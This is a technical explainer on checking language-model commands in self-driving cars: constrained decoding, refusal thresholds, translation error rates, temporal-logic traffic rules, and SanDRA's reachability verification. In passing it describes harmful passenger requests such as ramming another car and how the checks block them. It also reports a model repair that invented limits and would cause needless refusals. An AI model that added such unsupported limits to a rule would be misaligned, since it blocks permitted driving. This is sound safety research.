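Özgü and colleagues show the same distortion with a simple example. A model writes five-digit strings of zeros and ones, all equally likely, and the grammar accepts 17 of the 32. The only accepted string that starts with a zero is 00000. It should come up one time in 17, but with masking it comes up half the time, because the mask checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write one.

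They correct this by multiplying each allowed token's probability by the estimated chance that the model would go on to produce a valid output. In the driving example, the ideal factors are 0.02 for `turn` and 1 for `slow_down`, which would reduce the probability of a turn to about 7 percent. Retrying gives the same 7 percent if each attempt is a fresh random draw, but it takes almost five attempts on average. In tests on logic formulas and database queries, generation with Özgü and colleagues' learned correction took at most 25 percent longer than with plain masking. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask on and rewards it for whole outputs. Neither method has a published test on driving commands.

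How much this matters for driving depends on the request. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) reports that imposing the format too early lowered performance on school mathematics by over 30 percent but made hardly any difference in classification. Choosing `slow_down` for "a touch slower, please" is close to classification. "I'm late, get past this truck" requires more reasoning, so it may help to let the model write freely before the mask is applied. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), a free draft raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 15 to 39 percent, with the final answer still in a strict format. Generating the draft takes extra time, and the delay may be too long for a moving car.

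### When no command is right

Nguyen and colleagues assume in their proof that the grammar contains the right answer. That assumption fails for "Open the window" because the four-command grammar has no right answer to it.

Suppose the model puts 97 percent of its probability on openings such as "I can't", 1.5 percent on `stop`, 1.2 percent on `turn` and 0.3 percent on `slow_down`. After masking, the car has a 50 percent chance of stopping, a 40 percent chance of turning and a 10 percent chance of slowing down. Nothing in the resulting command shows that its original probability was 1.5 percent or less.

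The software could record Z, which is only 0.03 here, and ask the passenger again whenever it is very low. The threshold would have to be chosen carefully, because the word "Sure" alone lowered Z to 0.33 in the first example. Adding `refuse` and `ask_again` to the grammar, so that the model can choose them like any other command, is simpler and more reliable.

Aburaddaha and Rawashdeh limited the model in their pothole system to six recommended maneuvers, all within the car's own lane, because the camera covers only that lane. Warnings that advised leaving the lane fell from 48.4 to 6.1 percent of 1,119 scenes. The remaining cases were all in the written explanations, which the grammar didn't restrict. If a car read such an explanation aloud, the people inside could expect a lane change that the command doesn't include.

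The model also recommended slowing down in 1,089 of the 1,119 scenes. This is a sensible default for potholes. Three people compared its warnings with a larger cloud model's, without knowing which was which, and rated the smaller model's warnings safer. But a system that translates passengers' requests would be useless if it answered nearly all of them the same way.

*Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) builds refusal and clarification into the translation step. It uses Jev, a model released in September 2026 that receives a set of questions with fixed answers and returns a probability for each answer, so there is no text to parse. The system asks Jev four questions about every request: whether it explicitly asks the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law; whether it has nothing to do with driving; how aggressive a style it asks for; and which maneuver it names,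 if any. The system refuses the request if the probability that it is unsafe is 0.8 or more, and holds it for clarification if the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. It ignores requests that are probably not about driving and carries out the rest.

This means the system doesn't have to act on every sentence, though the questions cover only the wording of the request, not the traffic around the car.

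### How often the translation is wrong

Seegert and colleagues tested translation with 200 instructions they wrote themselves, spread about evenly over the five categories and a sixth group of out-of-scope requests. Software read the instructions aloud, and the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, received the audio. It gave the correct command for 194 of them, or 97.0 percent.

| What the prompt contained, besides the description of the format | Correct |
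|---|---|
| Examples and the car's status | 97.0% |
| Examples only | 96.0% |
| The car's status only | 73.0% |
| Neither | 66.3% |

Most of the accuracy came from the examples in the prompt. Without them, the model made 54 errors instead of 6, even though it still had a full description of the format. Editing the examples can therefore affect the car's safety without any change to the driving software. The examples added almost no time, since all four versions took about equally long.

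*Human-Centric Autonomous Systems With LLMs for User Command Reasoning*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, reports a similar effect with models from 2023. GPT-3.5 had to answer eight yes-or-no questions about what each spoken command would require of the car. It got all eight right for 26 percent of commands without examples and 40 percent with two, and further examples added almost nothing. On a larger set of 1,099 commands, the stronger GPT-4 answered 89 percent of the individual questions correctly but got all eight right for only 38 percent of commands. Independent errors would produce about the same result, since 0.89 to the eighth power is 0.39. Today's models are much better, but errors still add up because a command with five fields is right only if all five are.

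Only one of the six errors in the Munich test was in a parameter, where the model confused sideways with forward acceleration. In the other five, the model chose the wrong category or action. Limits on parameter values don't catch these errors, because a wrong action can still be in the mapping and have all its values in range. Seegert and colleagues don't say which actions the model confused. This matters because starting to drive when the passenger wanted to stop is dangerous, while reporting the speed instead of the speed limit is a nuisance.

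Six errors in 200 requests is a rate of 3 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6 percent, or from one wrong command in 90 requests to one in 16. A test of this size would produce six or more errors only about once in 40 times if the true rate were 1.1 percent, and six or fewer about as rarely if it were 6.4 percent. At a 3 percent error rate, a passenger who makes ten requests on a trip has about a one in four chance of at least one wrong command.

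This range accounts only for sampling error. The test used a synthetic voice, without mumbling, restarts or a radio in the background, and Seegert and colleagues write that they did not exhaustively test ambiguous requests. The error rate with real passengers is probably higher. Seegert and colleagues also compare their result with 87.0 percent for Autoware.Flex, an earlier system whose commands follow the structure of the driving software. Their own format may have made the task easier, as they suggest, but the two tests also used different instructions and models.

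Qu and colleagues report even better results for Jev on 138 commands in English and Chinese. It named the right maneuver 98.9 percent of the time, blocked all 23 unsafe requests and none of the 105 safe ones, and took 0.14 seconds. GPT-4o-mini blocked the same requests but took 0.77 seconds. However, the researchers wrote the test set themselves. With only 23 unsafe requests, a system that misses about one in eight could still block them all.

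### "Is this correct?"

If every method gets some commands wrong, the car can check with the passenger before acting. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a simulated taxi designed to do this. GPT-4.1-mini reduces every request to one of three commands: drive faster, drive more carefully, or stop. It then asks, "You want me to [action], is this correct?" Once the passenger confirms, the command goes to driving software trained to carry it out while obeying traffic lights, yielding to pedestrians and keeping its distance.

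With only three commands available, a harmful request such as "Ram the car next to us" can at worst become "drive faster". But the prompt requires the model to choose one of the three for every request and to output only the question, so a passenger who wants the window open will be asked about driving style. Braoui and colleagues don't describe what the taxi does if the passenger says no.

The model chose the correct command for 32 of 33 requests. Its one error was to read a request to stop as a request to drive more carefully, which Braoui and colleagues call relevant to safety. Asking the passenger to confirm the command would probably have caught this error, because someone who wants to get out would notice a question about careful driving. Because the test was so small, the true error rate could be as high as about 16 percent.

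The taxi keeps driving while it asks the passenger to confirm a command. If the question and answer take four seconds, a car at 50 km/h covers 56 m, and the passenger then has to repeat the request. The taxi waits for a yes even when it has correctly understood "stop", which the researchers intend for emergencies. It would be better to start slowing down at once and ask while slowing.

Confirmation catches only errors that the passenger can hear. The passenger can notice a wrong speed if the question is "Shall I drive at up to 90?" but not if it is "Shall I change the speed?" Ordinary software should also generate the question from the command itself, because a language model that writes the two separately could ask about 30 and send 180.

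The number of errors passengers would catch in practice is unknown. Braoui and colleagues scored the model's questions, but no passengers answered them. People who hear the same question on every trip may well start saying yes without listening, which is a reason to ask only when the translation is uncertain. Qu and colleagues' system does this by holding only the requests in its middle range. In their simulations, nobody answered, and the system didn't carry those requests out.

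The Munich system reports to the passenger after Autoware has accepted or rejected the command, instead of asking first. The report requires a second call to the model, which takes another 1.8 seconds. Reporting afterward is adequate for a new speed limit, which the passenger can correct a moment later, but it is too late for a lane change that has already begun.

None of these checks stops a passenger who means harm, because they only compare the command with what the passenger wants. If a passenger tells the car to cut off the van beside it, and the car asks the passenger to confirm a lane change, the passenger will say yes.

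## How is a traffic rule written so that a plan can be tested against it?

A pre-execution check can stop a passenger from making the car cut in too close to another only if the check includes a rule about distance. Lawmakers write traffic codes for people, and courts decide afterward whether a particular gap was large enough. Engineers have to replace "large enough" with a number so that the car can test a gap before it moves into it.

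### From legal sentence to formula

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations, the StVO, generally requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead that they can stop even if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned this and other highway rules into formulas in four steps:

1. They collected the legal sources. Besides the StVO, these were the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (the treaty behind many national traffic codes), court decisions and advice from lawyers.
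2. They stated each rule precisely in ordinary language, which lawyers can check without knowing any logic.
3. They defined the predicates that the statement needs.
4. They combined the predicates into a temporal-logic formula that matches the statement.

The precise version of the safe-distance rule says roughly that the ego vehicle must keep enough distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision, even if one or more of them suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, the ego vehicle has three seconds from the start of the cut-in to restore the safe distance. Section 4(1) doesn't mention cut-ins, but without this addition even a carefully driven car would break the rule whenever another vehicle cut in too closely.

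The statement needs four predicates:

| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| `in_same_lane` | The two vehicles occupy at least one lane in common. |
| `in_front_of` | The other vehicle's rear bumper is ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper. |
| `cut_in` | The other vehicle is partly in the ego vehicle's lane, partly in another, and heading into the ego vehicle's lane. |
| `keeps_safe_distance` | The gap is larger than the safe distance. |

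The formula, with the time limit filled in, is

G( in_same_lane ∧ in_front_of ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) ) ⇒ keeps_safe_distance )

The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⇒ mean "and", "not" and "if … then". G is "always", O[0, 3 s] means "at some moment in the last three seconds", and P means "at the previous moment". A cut-in has just started if it is under way now but was not at the previous moment. The whole line means that at every moment, if a vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not start cutting in during the last three seconds, the gap is safe. Logicians call this notation metric temporal logic because its operators carry time limits.

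An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The "if" part of this rule is false for three seconds after a cut-in, so the ego vehicle could even accelerate toward the other car during that time without breaking the rule. The exemption doesn't apply when the ego vehicle itself changes lanes, because `cut_in` describes only the other vehicle. As soon as any part of the ego vehicle enters the left lane, it needs a safe gap to the car ahead in that lane.

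When the ego vehicle changes lanes, none of the nine rules that Maierhofer and colleagues print protects the car behind it in the new lane, although they also refer to a longer list online. A check has to cover that danger with another rule or a separate collision test.

### How large is a safe distance?

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at speed v and the leader at speed w. The leader brakes as hard as it can, at b, and stops after w²/(2b), because it takes w/b seconds to stop and its average speed while stopping is w/2. The ego vehicle first covers v·t during its reaction time t, then brakes at a and needs another v²/(2a). It stops behind the leader if the gap is larger than the difference between the two stopping distances:

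safe distance = v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + v·t

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 6 m/s², b = 10 m/s² and t = 0.4 s. The ego vehicle travels 8 m during its reaction time and 33.3 m while braking, and the leader travels 20 m while braking. The safe distance is 8 + 33.3 − 20 = 21.3 m.

These values are only an example, and the result depends heavily on them. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a = 10, b = 10.5 and t = 0.3 for their tests. German drivers also have a rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, which Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) mention in their survey of the field in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*.

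| Basis | Safe distance with both cars at 72 km/h |
|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 21.3 m |
| Test values of Maierhofer and colleagues | 7.0 m |
| Half the speedometer reading | 36 m |

All three are interpretations of the same legal duty. The 7 m gap would alarm most passengers, and it is safe only if the ego vehicle can brake at 10 m/s², which requires good tyres and a dry road. The formula requires a much larger gap when the ego vehicle is faster than the vehicle ahead. With the same test values, a car at 35 m/s behind a truck at 25 m/s needs a gap of 42 m.

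The formula also assumes that the leader can brake harder than the ego vehicle. Without this assumption, comparing where the two cars stop is not enough to rule out a collision. Suppose an ego vehicle at 20 m/s can brake at 10 m/s², and a leader at 10 m/s can brake at only 2 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.3 s, the formula gives a safe distance of 1 m, because the leader would travel 25 m before stopping. But at that distance, the ego vehicle would hit the leader within about a tenth of a second.

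### Needless braking and speed limits

Section 4(1) also forbids the driver in front to brake hard without a compelling reason. Maierhofer and colleagues count braking as unnecessary if the ego vehicle decelerates at more than 2 m/s² with no vehicle ahead in the lane, or if it brakes more than 2 m/s² harder than a vehicle ahead that is at a safe distance. The formula is G(¬unnecessary_braking).

The formula is short because the predicate defines what counts as a reason to brake hard, and the only reason it includes is a vehicle ahead. A car that brakes hard for a mattress on the road therefore breaks the rule unless the perception system has classified the mattress as a vehicle.

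The printed definition of this predicate also appears to contain a one-symbol error, which is easy to overlook but can reverse a rule. It has "if the car is braking, then …" where "the car is braking, and …" seems to be meant. An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a car that is not braking would count as braking needlessly. The software was probably correct, because about 95 percent of the vehicles in the researchers' test obeyed the rule.

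The speed rule joins four limits with "and". The car must respect

- the posted limit of every lane it occupies,
- the limit for its type of vehicle,
- a speed from which it can stop within the distance it can see, and
- a speed from which it can slow down for the next sign without braking abruptly.

The third limit matters most in bad weather. If fog cuts the view to 60 m, the illustrative braking and reaction values above allow about 88 km/h, even if the signs permit more. Such a rule would also limit the effect of a command like μDrive's `increase_max_speed`, which has no upper limit of its own, provided that the command cannot change the rule.

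### By how much does a plan meet a rule?

Metric temporal logic in this form returns only true or false. Signal temporal logic, a related language, also returns a number called robustness. It is positive if the plan meets the rule and negative if it breaks it, and its size is the margin. For the predicate "the gap exceeds 21.3 m", the robustness at any moment is the gap minus 21.3 m. The rest follows from a few conventions:

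- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over the whole plan, and "eventually" takes the largest.

If a plan has gaps of 25, 23 and 20 m at three successive moments, with the speeds unchanged, the robustness values are 3.7, 1.7 and −1.3 m. The plan scores −1.3 m on "always keep a safe gap", so it fails that rule by 1.3 m. It scores 3.7 m on "eventually have a safe gap".

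The robustness score is useful for comparing plans that all pass. When Wang and colleagues tested μDrive against Chinese traffic law, they counted a robustness of zero or less as a violation. In one scenario, a turning car had failed to yield to traffic going straight and crashed. With a μDrive rule it yielded, and its robustness for that article of the law rose. In some traffic-light scenarios, robustness for one clause fell slightly but stayed above zero, a loss of margin that a yes-or-no test would not have shown.

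Robustness is a poor measure of danger, though. It doesn't account for duration, so a car that is 1.3 m too close for an instant scores the same as one that stays that close for a minute. It also mixes units when a rule joins distance and speed with "and". Engineers must then scale metres and metres per second before comparing them, and their choice of scale can determine which plan scores better.

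### How drivers score against the formulas

Maierhofer and colleagues applied eight of their nine rules to recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles on German highways. Of these vehicles, 62.9 percent kept a safe distance throughout, 77.9 percent kept to the speed limits, and only 36.6 percent obeyed all eight rules.

A car that obeyed every formula would therefore drive differently from most of the traffic around it. Maierhofer and colleagues expect little harm to traffic flow, because automated cars react faster and need less distance. In their survey, Manas and colleagues warn that cars that follow the rules strictly may disrupt traffic or encourage aggressive drivers to exploit them. Both could be right, because faster reactions reduce the gap a car needs but don't stop other drivers from cutting into it.

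Three rules, on stopping, on U-turns and reversing, and on leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles, scored 100 percent. Nobody in these recordings stopped, turned around or had to form an emergency lane, so the scores show that the formulas raise no false alarms in ordinary traffic, but not that they would catch a violation.

### What resists formalization

Vague words cause the most obvious trouble. Section 3(2) of the StVO forbids driving so slowly, without good reason, that the car impedes traffic. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, describe an existing definition of "impede" as falling below a threshold for the difference in speed. Someone has to choose that threshold, and many others like it:

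| What the law asks | What the formulas of 2020 and 2022 test |
|---|---|
| Don't impede traffic | The car is less than 15 m/s (54 km/h) below the speed it could drive. |
| Stop at a stop sign | The car stands still for three seconds, less than 1 m from the stop line. |
| Don't endanger crossing traffic | The other car doesn't brake at 1 m/s² or more within 15 m behind the ego vehicle, and fixed time gaps separate the two where their paths cross. |

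Each number makes the rule testable but also creates new mistakes. A driver who waits five seconds at a stop sign, but 1.5 m before the line, breaks the formula without doing anything dangerous. On a highway without a speed limit, a car doing 80 km/h passes the first test. "Good reason" is also narrower than in ordinary speech, because it includes slow traffic ahead and poor visibility but not a damaged tyre.

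Engineers can also take thresholds from what people do. The survey describes one team that used hundreds of recorded lane changes to set how far a car can drift sideways before it interferes with others, and another that allows 5 percent above the speed limit to match real enforcement. Such thresholds make a car stand out less in traffic, but relying on them too much is risky because the 2020 recordings show that many drivers follow too closely.

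Exceptions add to the work of formalizing a traffic rule. For example, a solid line forbids crossing, but a driver may cross it with caution to get around a stalled vehicle. Manas and Paschke, whose work the survey describes, write a base rule and then add layers of exceptions so that the software can distinguish a justified violation from an unjustified one. But each layer needs its own predicates, here for "stalled" and "with caution", and "with caution" is as vague as anything in the original law.

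Rules can also conflict. If the check joins all its rules with "and", and no plan can satisfy two of them at once, it rejects every plan. One remedy is a rulebook, which ranks the rules so that the car breaks the less important one. In Censi and colleagues' rulebook, as described in the survey, not harming pedestrians ranks above traffic law, which ranks above local courtesies such as taking turns where lanes merge. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) joins traffic rules to the formula for each proposed maneuver to reject unsafe ones. The next section includes a case where two of those rules conflict.

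Traffic rules also differ between jurisdictions. Most US states let drivers turn right at a red light unless a sign forbids it, whereas German drivers need a green arrow sign and have to stop first. Keeping the rules in a replaceable database helps, but the car also has to determine which rules apply at its location. The US Federal Highway Administration began developing a prototype of such a database in 2021.

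Finally, some formulas contain predicates that a car on the road cannot compute. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) uses predicates for whether another car is about to turn left and whether it will be in the ego vehicle's path within a second. Software checking a recording can look ahead to find out, but a car on the road has to predict both, so the accuracy of the verdict depends on how accurate the prediction is. Similarly, the safe distance depends on how hard the car can brake, which depends on the road's grip, and the car usually can't measure grip until it uses it.

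### How much of the traffic code exists as formulas?

The 2020 highway paper includes nine rules, and the 2022 intersection paper includes five, which cover stop signs, traffic lights, right before left, priority signs and left turns. By a rough count, these 14 rules draw on about a dozen of the StVO's fifty or so sections and cover most of those only in part. More rules are available online, and other groups have formalized their own.

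The intersection rules also cover only cars meeting other cars, and they assume a clear view. They exclude pedestrians, cyclists, buses, rail vehicles, crossings and signals from police officers. This gap matters because turning and priority mistakes, together with related errors such as reversing and pulling out, accounted for 36.5 percent of car accidents in Germany in 2019. Insufficient distance and inappropriate speed, which are easier to formalize, accounted for 26.9 percent.

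According to the survey, most research covers only some traffic rules, such as those for highway driving or basic signals, and encoding even one country's full traffic code remains very difficult. In *A Qualitative Analysis of the German Road Traffic Regulations (StVO)*, Schmid, Schallau and colleagues (2025) also find that existing methods cover limited subsets. They attribute this to vague wording, unstated assumptions and missing numbers in the rules, and recommend that lawmakers write future ones with software in mind.

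Cars follow some traffic rules that have no formula. *No More Traffic Tickets* (Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers usually scatter traffic rules across the driving software, where they remain implicit. The paper argues for putting the rules in one explicit, central place, so that a car can fully control its own compliance unless other road users break the rules. That is right for the written rules, but any gaps that a central rule set makes visible still have to be filled.

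### Formulas written by language models

Writing formulas by hand takes legal and mathematical skill, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) had a language model translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic step by step, guided by examples. They report high accuracy on rules they compiled themselves, but they intended the system to work with a person in the loop.

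A later experiment shows why that person is still needed. Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, asked language models to repair a rule that predicts when an automated car will stay in its lane. The rule describes the car's abilities rather than a traffic law, but the repair task is similar. Its predictions were wrong in 27 of 198 simulated runs. Each model received the rule, a grammar of comparisons joined by "and" and "or", and evidence of how small changes to a run's conditions would reverse its outcome. With all eight model variants, the number of wrong predictions fell to zero.

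That sounds better than it is. The software checked each proposed repair against the same 198 runs before accepting it, so a perfect score on those runs was partly built in. Experts then examined whether the conditions in each new rule had any basis in the data and the car's stated operating range. GPT-5 in its thinking mode scored 1.0, GPT-5 in its instant mode 0.7, and DeepSeek's reasoning mode 0.5. The errors were of several kinds:

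- **Broken format.** DeepSeek's reasoning mode wrapped its rule in an extra list. The grammar was only part of the prompt, without the masking described in the previous section, and a parser would have rejected this output.
- **Invented limits.** One repair changed "greater than 0" to "between 0 and 8" without support from the operating range. Such a rule looks safer but leads to needless refusals.
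- **New variables.** Gemini Pro added conditions on a quantity that the original rule didn't use, with a well-organised explanation for each.

The example Gaaloul and colleagues use to illustrate their method shows a worse problem. The original rule predicts success when the vehicle ahead is less than 5 units away. A run at 4.2 units fails and a run at 4.0 succeeds, so the repaired rule requires less than 4.1 units. The repaired rule fits both runs but implies that following more closely is safer. No grammar can detect this error, because "less than" and "greater than" are both grammatically valid.

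Having a model read the law while the car is driving is riskier still. Manas and colleagues warn in their survey that models may invent rules, misread exceptions or reach inconsistent conclusions. They describe a safer alternative in which legal experts write rules in a restricted form of English, similar to a command grammar. Ordinary software then converts the rules into formulas, with the same result every time.

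A mistake in a formula does more harm than a mistake in translating a passenger's request, because it affects every later check in every car that uses the formula, including the checks that should catch bad translations. A bad translation affects only one command, and the passenger may notice it or the pre-execution check may still stop it.

A mistake that makes the safe distance too short is also harder to notice than one that makes it too long. If someone drops the reaction time from the safe-distance formula, the illustrative 21.3 m becomes 13.3 m, and nobody notices until a vehicle ahead brakes hard. If someone instead adds the leader's stopping distance where it should be subtracted, the result is 61.3 m. The car then keeps refusing ordinary maneuvers, and passengers complain within a day.

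Engineers can test a formula before any car uses it. Replaying ordinary traffic reveals rules that are too strict, but a rule that never applies would also show 100 percent compliance. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore also tested their intersection rules on scenarios they built by hand. These included a car running a red light and a car taking the right of way from a vehicle that had it, and the formulas flagged both.

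## How does reachability analysis reject an unsafe maneuver?

A formula can judge a finished plan, but a command like "change to the right lane" leaves open when and how sharply the car moves over, and some of these options may be safe while others cause a crash. Reachability analysis examines all the options together. For each moment of the next few seconds, it computes the reachable set, meaning all the positions and speeds the ego vehicle could have by then, and removes those that involve a collision or a broken rule. If nothing remains at some moment, the car has no acceptable way to carry out the command.

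*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) proposed running this kind of proof during the drive, because every traffic situation is unique. SanDRA, which Lin and colleagues built at the Technical University of Munich, uses such proofs to check commands from a language model.

### Seven actions and twelve pairs

SanDRA gives the model the passenger's request and a written description of the road, the weather, the ego vehicle's motion, the nearby road users and the traffic rules. Ordinary software first removes any action the road doesn't allow, such as a left lane change where there is no left lane. The model then ranks a few pairs of actions, usually three, from best to worst. Each pair combines one of four speed actions with one of three lane actions.

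Each action has a fixed formula, in which *a* is the car's acceleration in m/s²:

| Action | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | G(−0.2 ≤ *a* ≤ 0.2) | The speed stays nearly constant throughout. |
| ACCELERATE | G(*a* > 0.2) | The car speeds up throughout. |
| DECELERATE | G(*a* < −0.2) | The car slows down throughout. |
| STOP | FG(standstill) | The car comes to a standstill and stays there. |
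| FOLLOW-LANE | G(in current lane) | The car stays in its lane throughout. |
| LEFT-LANE | FG(in left lane) | The car reaches the left lane and stays there. |
| RIGHT-LANE | FG(in right lane) | The car reaches the right lane and stays there. |

FG combines the two operators to mean "eventually always". Because the check looks just a few seconds ahead, the condition only has to hold at the end of that period, called the horizon.

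These definitions differ from everyday usage in ways that affect the verdict. As printed, "in lane" is true if any part of the car is in the lane, so a car that ends up straddling the line counts as having completed its lane change. Speeding up for one second and then holding that speed matches none of the four speed actions. The test settings limit braking to 6 m/s², so the car can stop within a 2.5-second horizon only from about 54 km/h or less. At higher speeds the check would reject STOP even on an empty road.

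The software joins each pair's two formulas and the traffic rules with "and", then tests the pairs in the order the model ranked them. It sends the first pair that passes to the car. If none passes, or if the model's answer is late or unusable, the car carries out its fallback maneuver. The passenger's words affect only the ranking, so a claim that the road is clear can't enlarge a reachable set.

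### How a set grows and shrinks

SanDRA computes the sets with a toolbox that Irani Liu, Würsching and colleagues, in *CommonRoad-Reach*, describe. To include the formulas, it also draws on a method by Lercher and Althoff (2024), in *Specification-Compliant Reachability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles Using On-the-Fly Model Checking*. Put together, the computation goes like this:

1. The software starts with the car's measured position and speed. Measurements are never exact, so this is a small set instead of a single point.
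2. It moves the set forward by one time step, commonly 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, and applies every acceleration within the car's limits. The set grows.
3. It removes every state in which the car would overlap with the predicted position of another road user.
4. It splits the remaining set wherever a predicate changes from true to false, and discards the parts that violate the formula.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches the horizon or nothing is left.

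A car that isn't in the right lane yet hasn't violated RIGHT-LANE, so the fourth step has to track the car's progress. Lercher and Althoff convert each formula into an automaton, a small diagram of stages such as "not there yet" and "there", and label each part of the set with the stages it can be in. The software discards a part only when the automaton has no permitted next stage. An earlier method tested the formula after computing all the sets, so it spent time on areas the car could reach only by breaking a rule.

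For example, suppose the ego vehicle and the car ahead are in a single lane, 20 m apart, both driving at 20 m/s, and the ego vehicle can speed up or brake at up to 6 m/s². Positions in the table are distances from the ego vehicle's front bumper at the start.

| | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear of the car ahead, if it keeps its speed | 40 m | 60 m | 80 m |
| Rear of the car ahead, if it brakes at 10 m/s² | 35 m | 40 m | 40 m |
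| Ego vehicle, ACCELERATE | 20.1–23.0 m | 40.4–52.0 m | 60.9–87.0 m |
| Ego vehicle, KEEP | 19.9–20.1 m | 39.6–40.4 m | 59.1–60.9 m |
| Ego vehicle, DECELERATE | 17.0–19.9 m | 28.0–39.6 m | 33.0–59.1 m |

If the car ahead keeps its speed, all three actions pass. ACCELERATE loses the positions beyond 80 m after three seconds, but those from 60.9 to 80 m remain.

If the car ahead may brake hard, ACCELERATE fails after two seconds because even the rearmost position it can reach is past 40 m. KEEP leaves a 40 cm range of allowed positions after two seconds and none after three, so it also fails. DECELERATE passes because the positions from 33 to 40 m remain allowed.

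Whether a maneuver is rejected therefore depends on the prediction. A most-likely prediction gives each road user a single future path, often at constant speed. A set-based prediction covers every movement a road user could make under stated assumptions, including the hard braking in this example. SanDRA's full design uses the set-based prediction to determine which positions count as collisions and the most-likely prediction for the traffic rules.

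### "Drive faster"

In one test by Lin and colleagues, the ego vehicle approaches a traffic light in a German city. It is following another car at 7.7 m/s (28 km/h), is already braking at 2.1 m/s², and has a lane to its right. The passenger asks it to "drive faster". The language model, GPT-4o, ranks three pairs, and the software checks each one over the next 2.5 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds.

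1. **ACCELERATE and RIGHT-LANE.** After 2.3 seconds the reachable set has become very small. At 2.4 seconds it is empty, because the predicted position of the car ahead covers all of it. The check rejects the pair.
2. **KEEP and RIGHT-LANE.** The set again becomes empty because of collisions, and the check rejects this pair too.
3. **DECELERATE and FOLLOW-LANE.** The set doesn't become empty, even with the set-based prediction. A motion planner finds a path inside it, and does so faster than by searching the whole road.

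The first pair failed only one step before the horizon. A check that looked just 2.3 seconds ahead would probably have accepted it.

Lin and colleagues then add three traffic rules to the collision test: keep a safe distance, don't brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limit. With these rules, the third pair also fails. The ego vehicle is going too fast to satisfy the distance rule by braking smoothly, and braking hard would violate the rule against needless abrupt braking. No pair is left, so the car performs its fallback maneuver and brakes toward a standstill, although the passenger asked it to go faster.

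The conflict comes from the formulas more than from the law. The 2020 version of the braking rule permits hard braking behind a car that is too close, but Lin and colleagues count hard braking as justified only when it is part of the fallback, so no ordinary maneuver may brake abruptly, whatever the danger. The advantage is that hard braking always follows a path computed for emergencies. The drawback is that "brake firmly for a second" becomes an emergency stop, at least until a new pair of maneuver and fallback passes verification.

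The software also left some options untested. With two lane actions available there were eight possible pairs, and the model listed three of them.

### The test on 800 recorded scenarios

Lin and colleagues ran a larger test on 800 urban scenarios from MONA, a collection of traffic recordings from Munich. In each scenario, they replaced a recorded car with the ego vehicle and let the others follow their recorded paths. At least one of the model's three pairs passed the check in 99.8 percent of the scenarios. After the model was given extra training (fine-tuning) on recorded highway driving, its first-ranked pair alone passed in more than 99 percent.

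This measures how rarely the car would need its fallback, but provides little evidence that the accepted pairs were safe. The software checked them against where the other cars actually went, which a car on the road can't know in advance. The test also left out the traffic rules, because many of the recorded drivers had broken them. The scenarios were also easy, since over 98 percent of the recorded drivers stayed in their lane. DECELERATE and FOLLOW-LANE were the actions most likely to pass, so a model that always suggested slowing down in its lane would probably have scored well too.

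The model's suggestions passed the check more often when the request was to drive cautiously than with any other request, so the wording of a passenger's voice command affects how often the check rejects a suggestion. Putting the traffic rules into the prompt helped only slightly. Lin and colleagues conclude that the rules have to be part of the check, so that they are enforced whatever the model suggests.

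Verification took 0.033 seconds on average. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer, and a small model running locally took 0.67 seconds. At the speed in the traffic-light case, the car would travel 43 m while GPT-4o was answering, and the answer would arrive after the 2.5-second horizon had passed. The software must therefore start the check from the car's position when the answer arrives, not from the position in the prompt. An outdated ranking then causes more refusals, but not a crash.

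Checking all twelve pairs took longer than checking three but was still faster than waiting for the language model. It may therefore be better for the software to find every pair that passes first and then let the model choose among them. A reckless request could no longer fill the list with maneuvers that would fail the check, and the car would use its fallback only if no pair passed.

### SanDRA against DiLu on a simulated highway

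The recorded cars could not react to the ego vehicle. Lin and colleagues therefore also ran SanDRA in highway-env, a simple highway simulator, and compared it with DiLu. In DiLu, a language model chooses maneuvers using a memory of past drives, without a formal check. The passenger's request to SanDRA was "do not change lanes too often".

Each system drove 30 runs in each of three settings: four lanes with moderate traffic, four lanes with denser traffic, and five lanes with the same denser traffic. Each run lasted six seconds and consisted of 30 decisions, 0.2 seconds apart. Each cell below gives the results for the three settings in that order, and the distances include only runs that finished without a collision.

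| System | Runs without a collision | Distance driven | Steps on fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3 / 53.3 / 76.7% | 116.5 / 94.8 / 102.4 m | no fallback |
| SanDRA, most-likely prediction, no rules | 83.3 / 73.3 / 83.3% | 114.4 / 93.7 / 98.7 m | 6.5 / 6.8 / 7.3% |
| SanDRA, most-likely prediction, with rules | 100 / 96.7 / 100% | 84.4 / 68.4 / 72.5 m | 25.2 / 25.0 / 26.1% |
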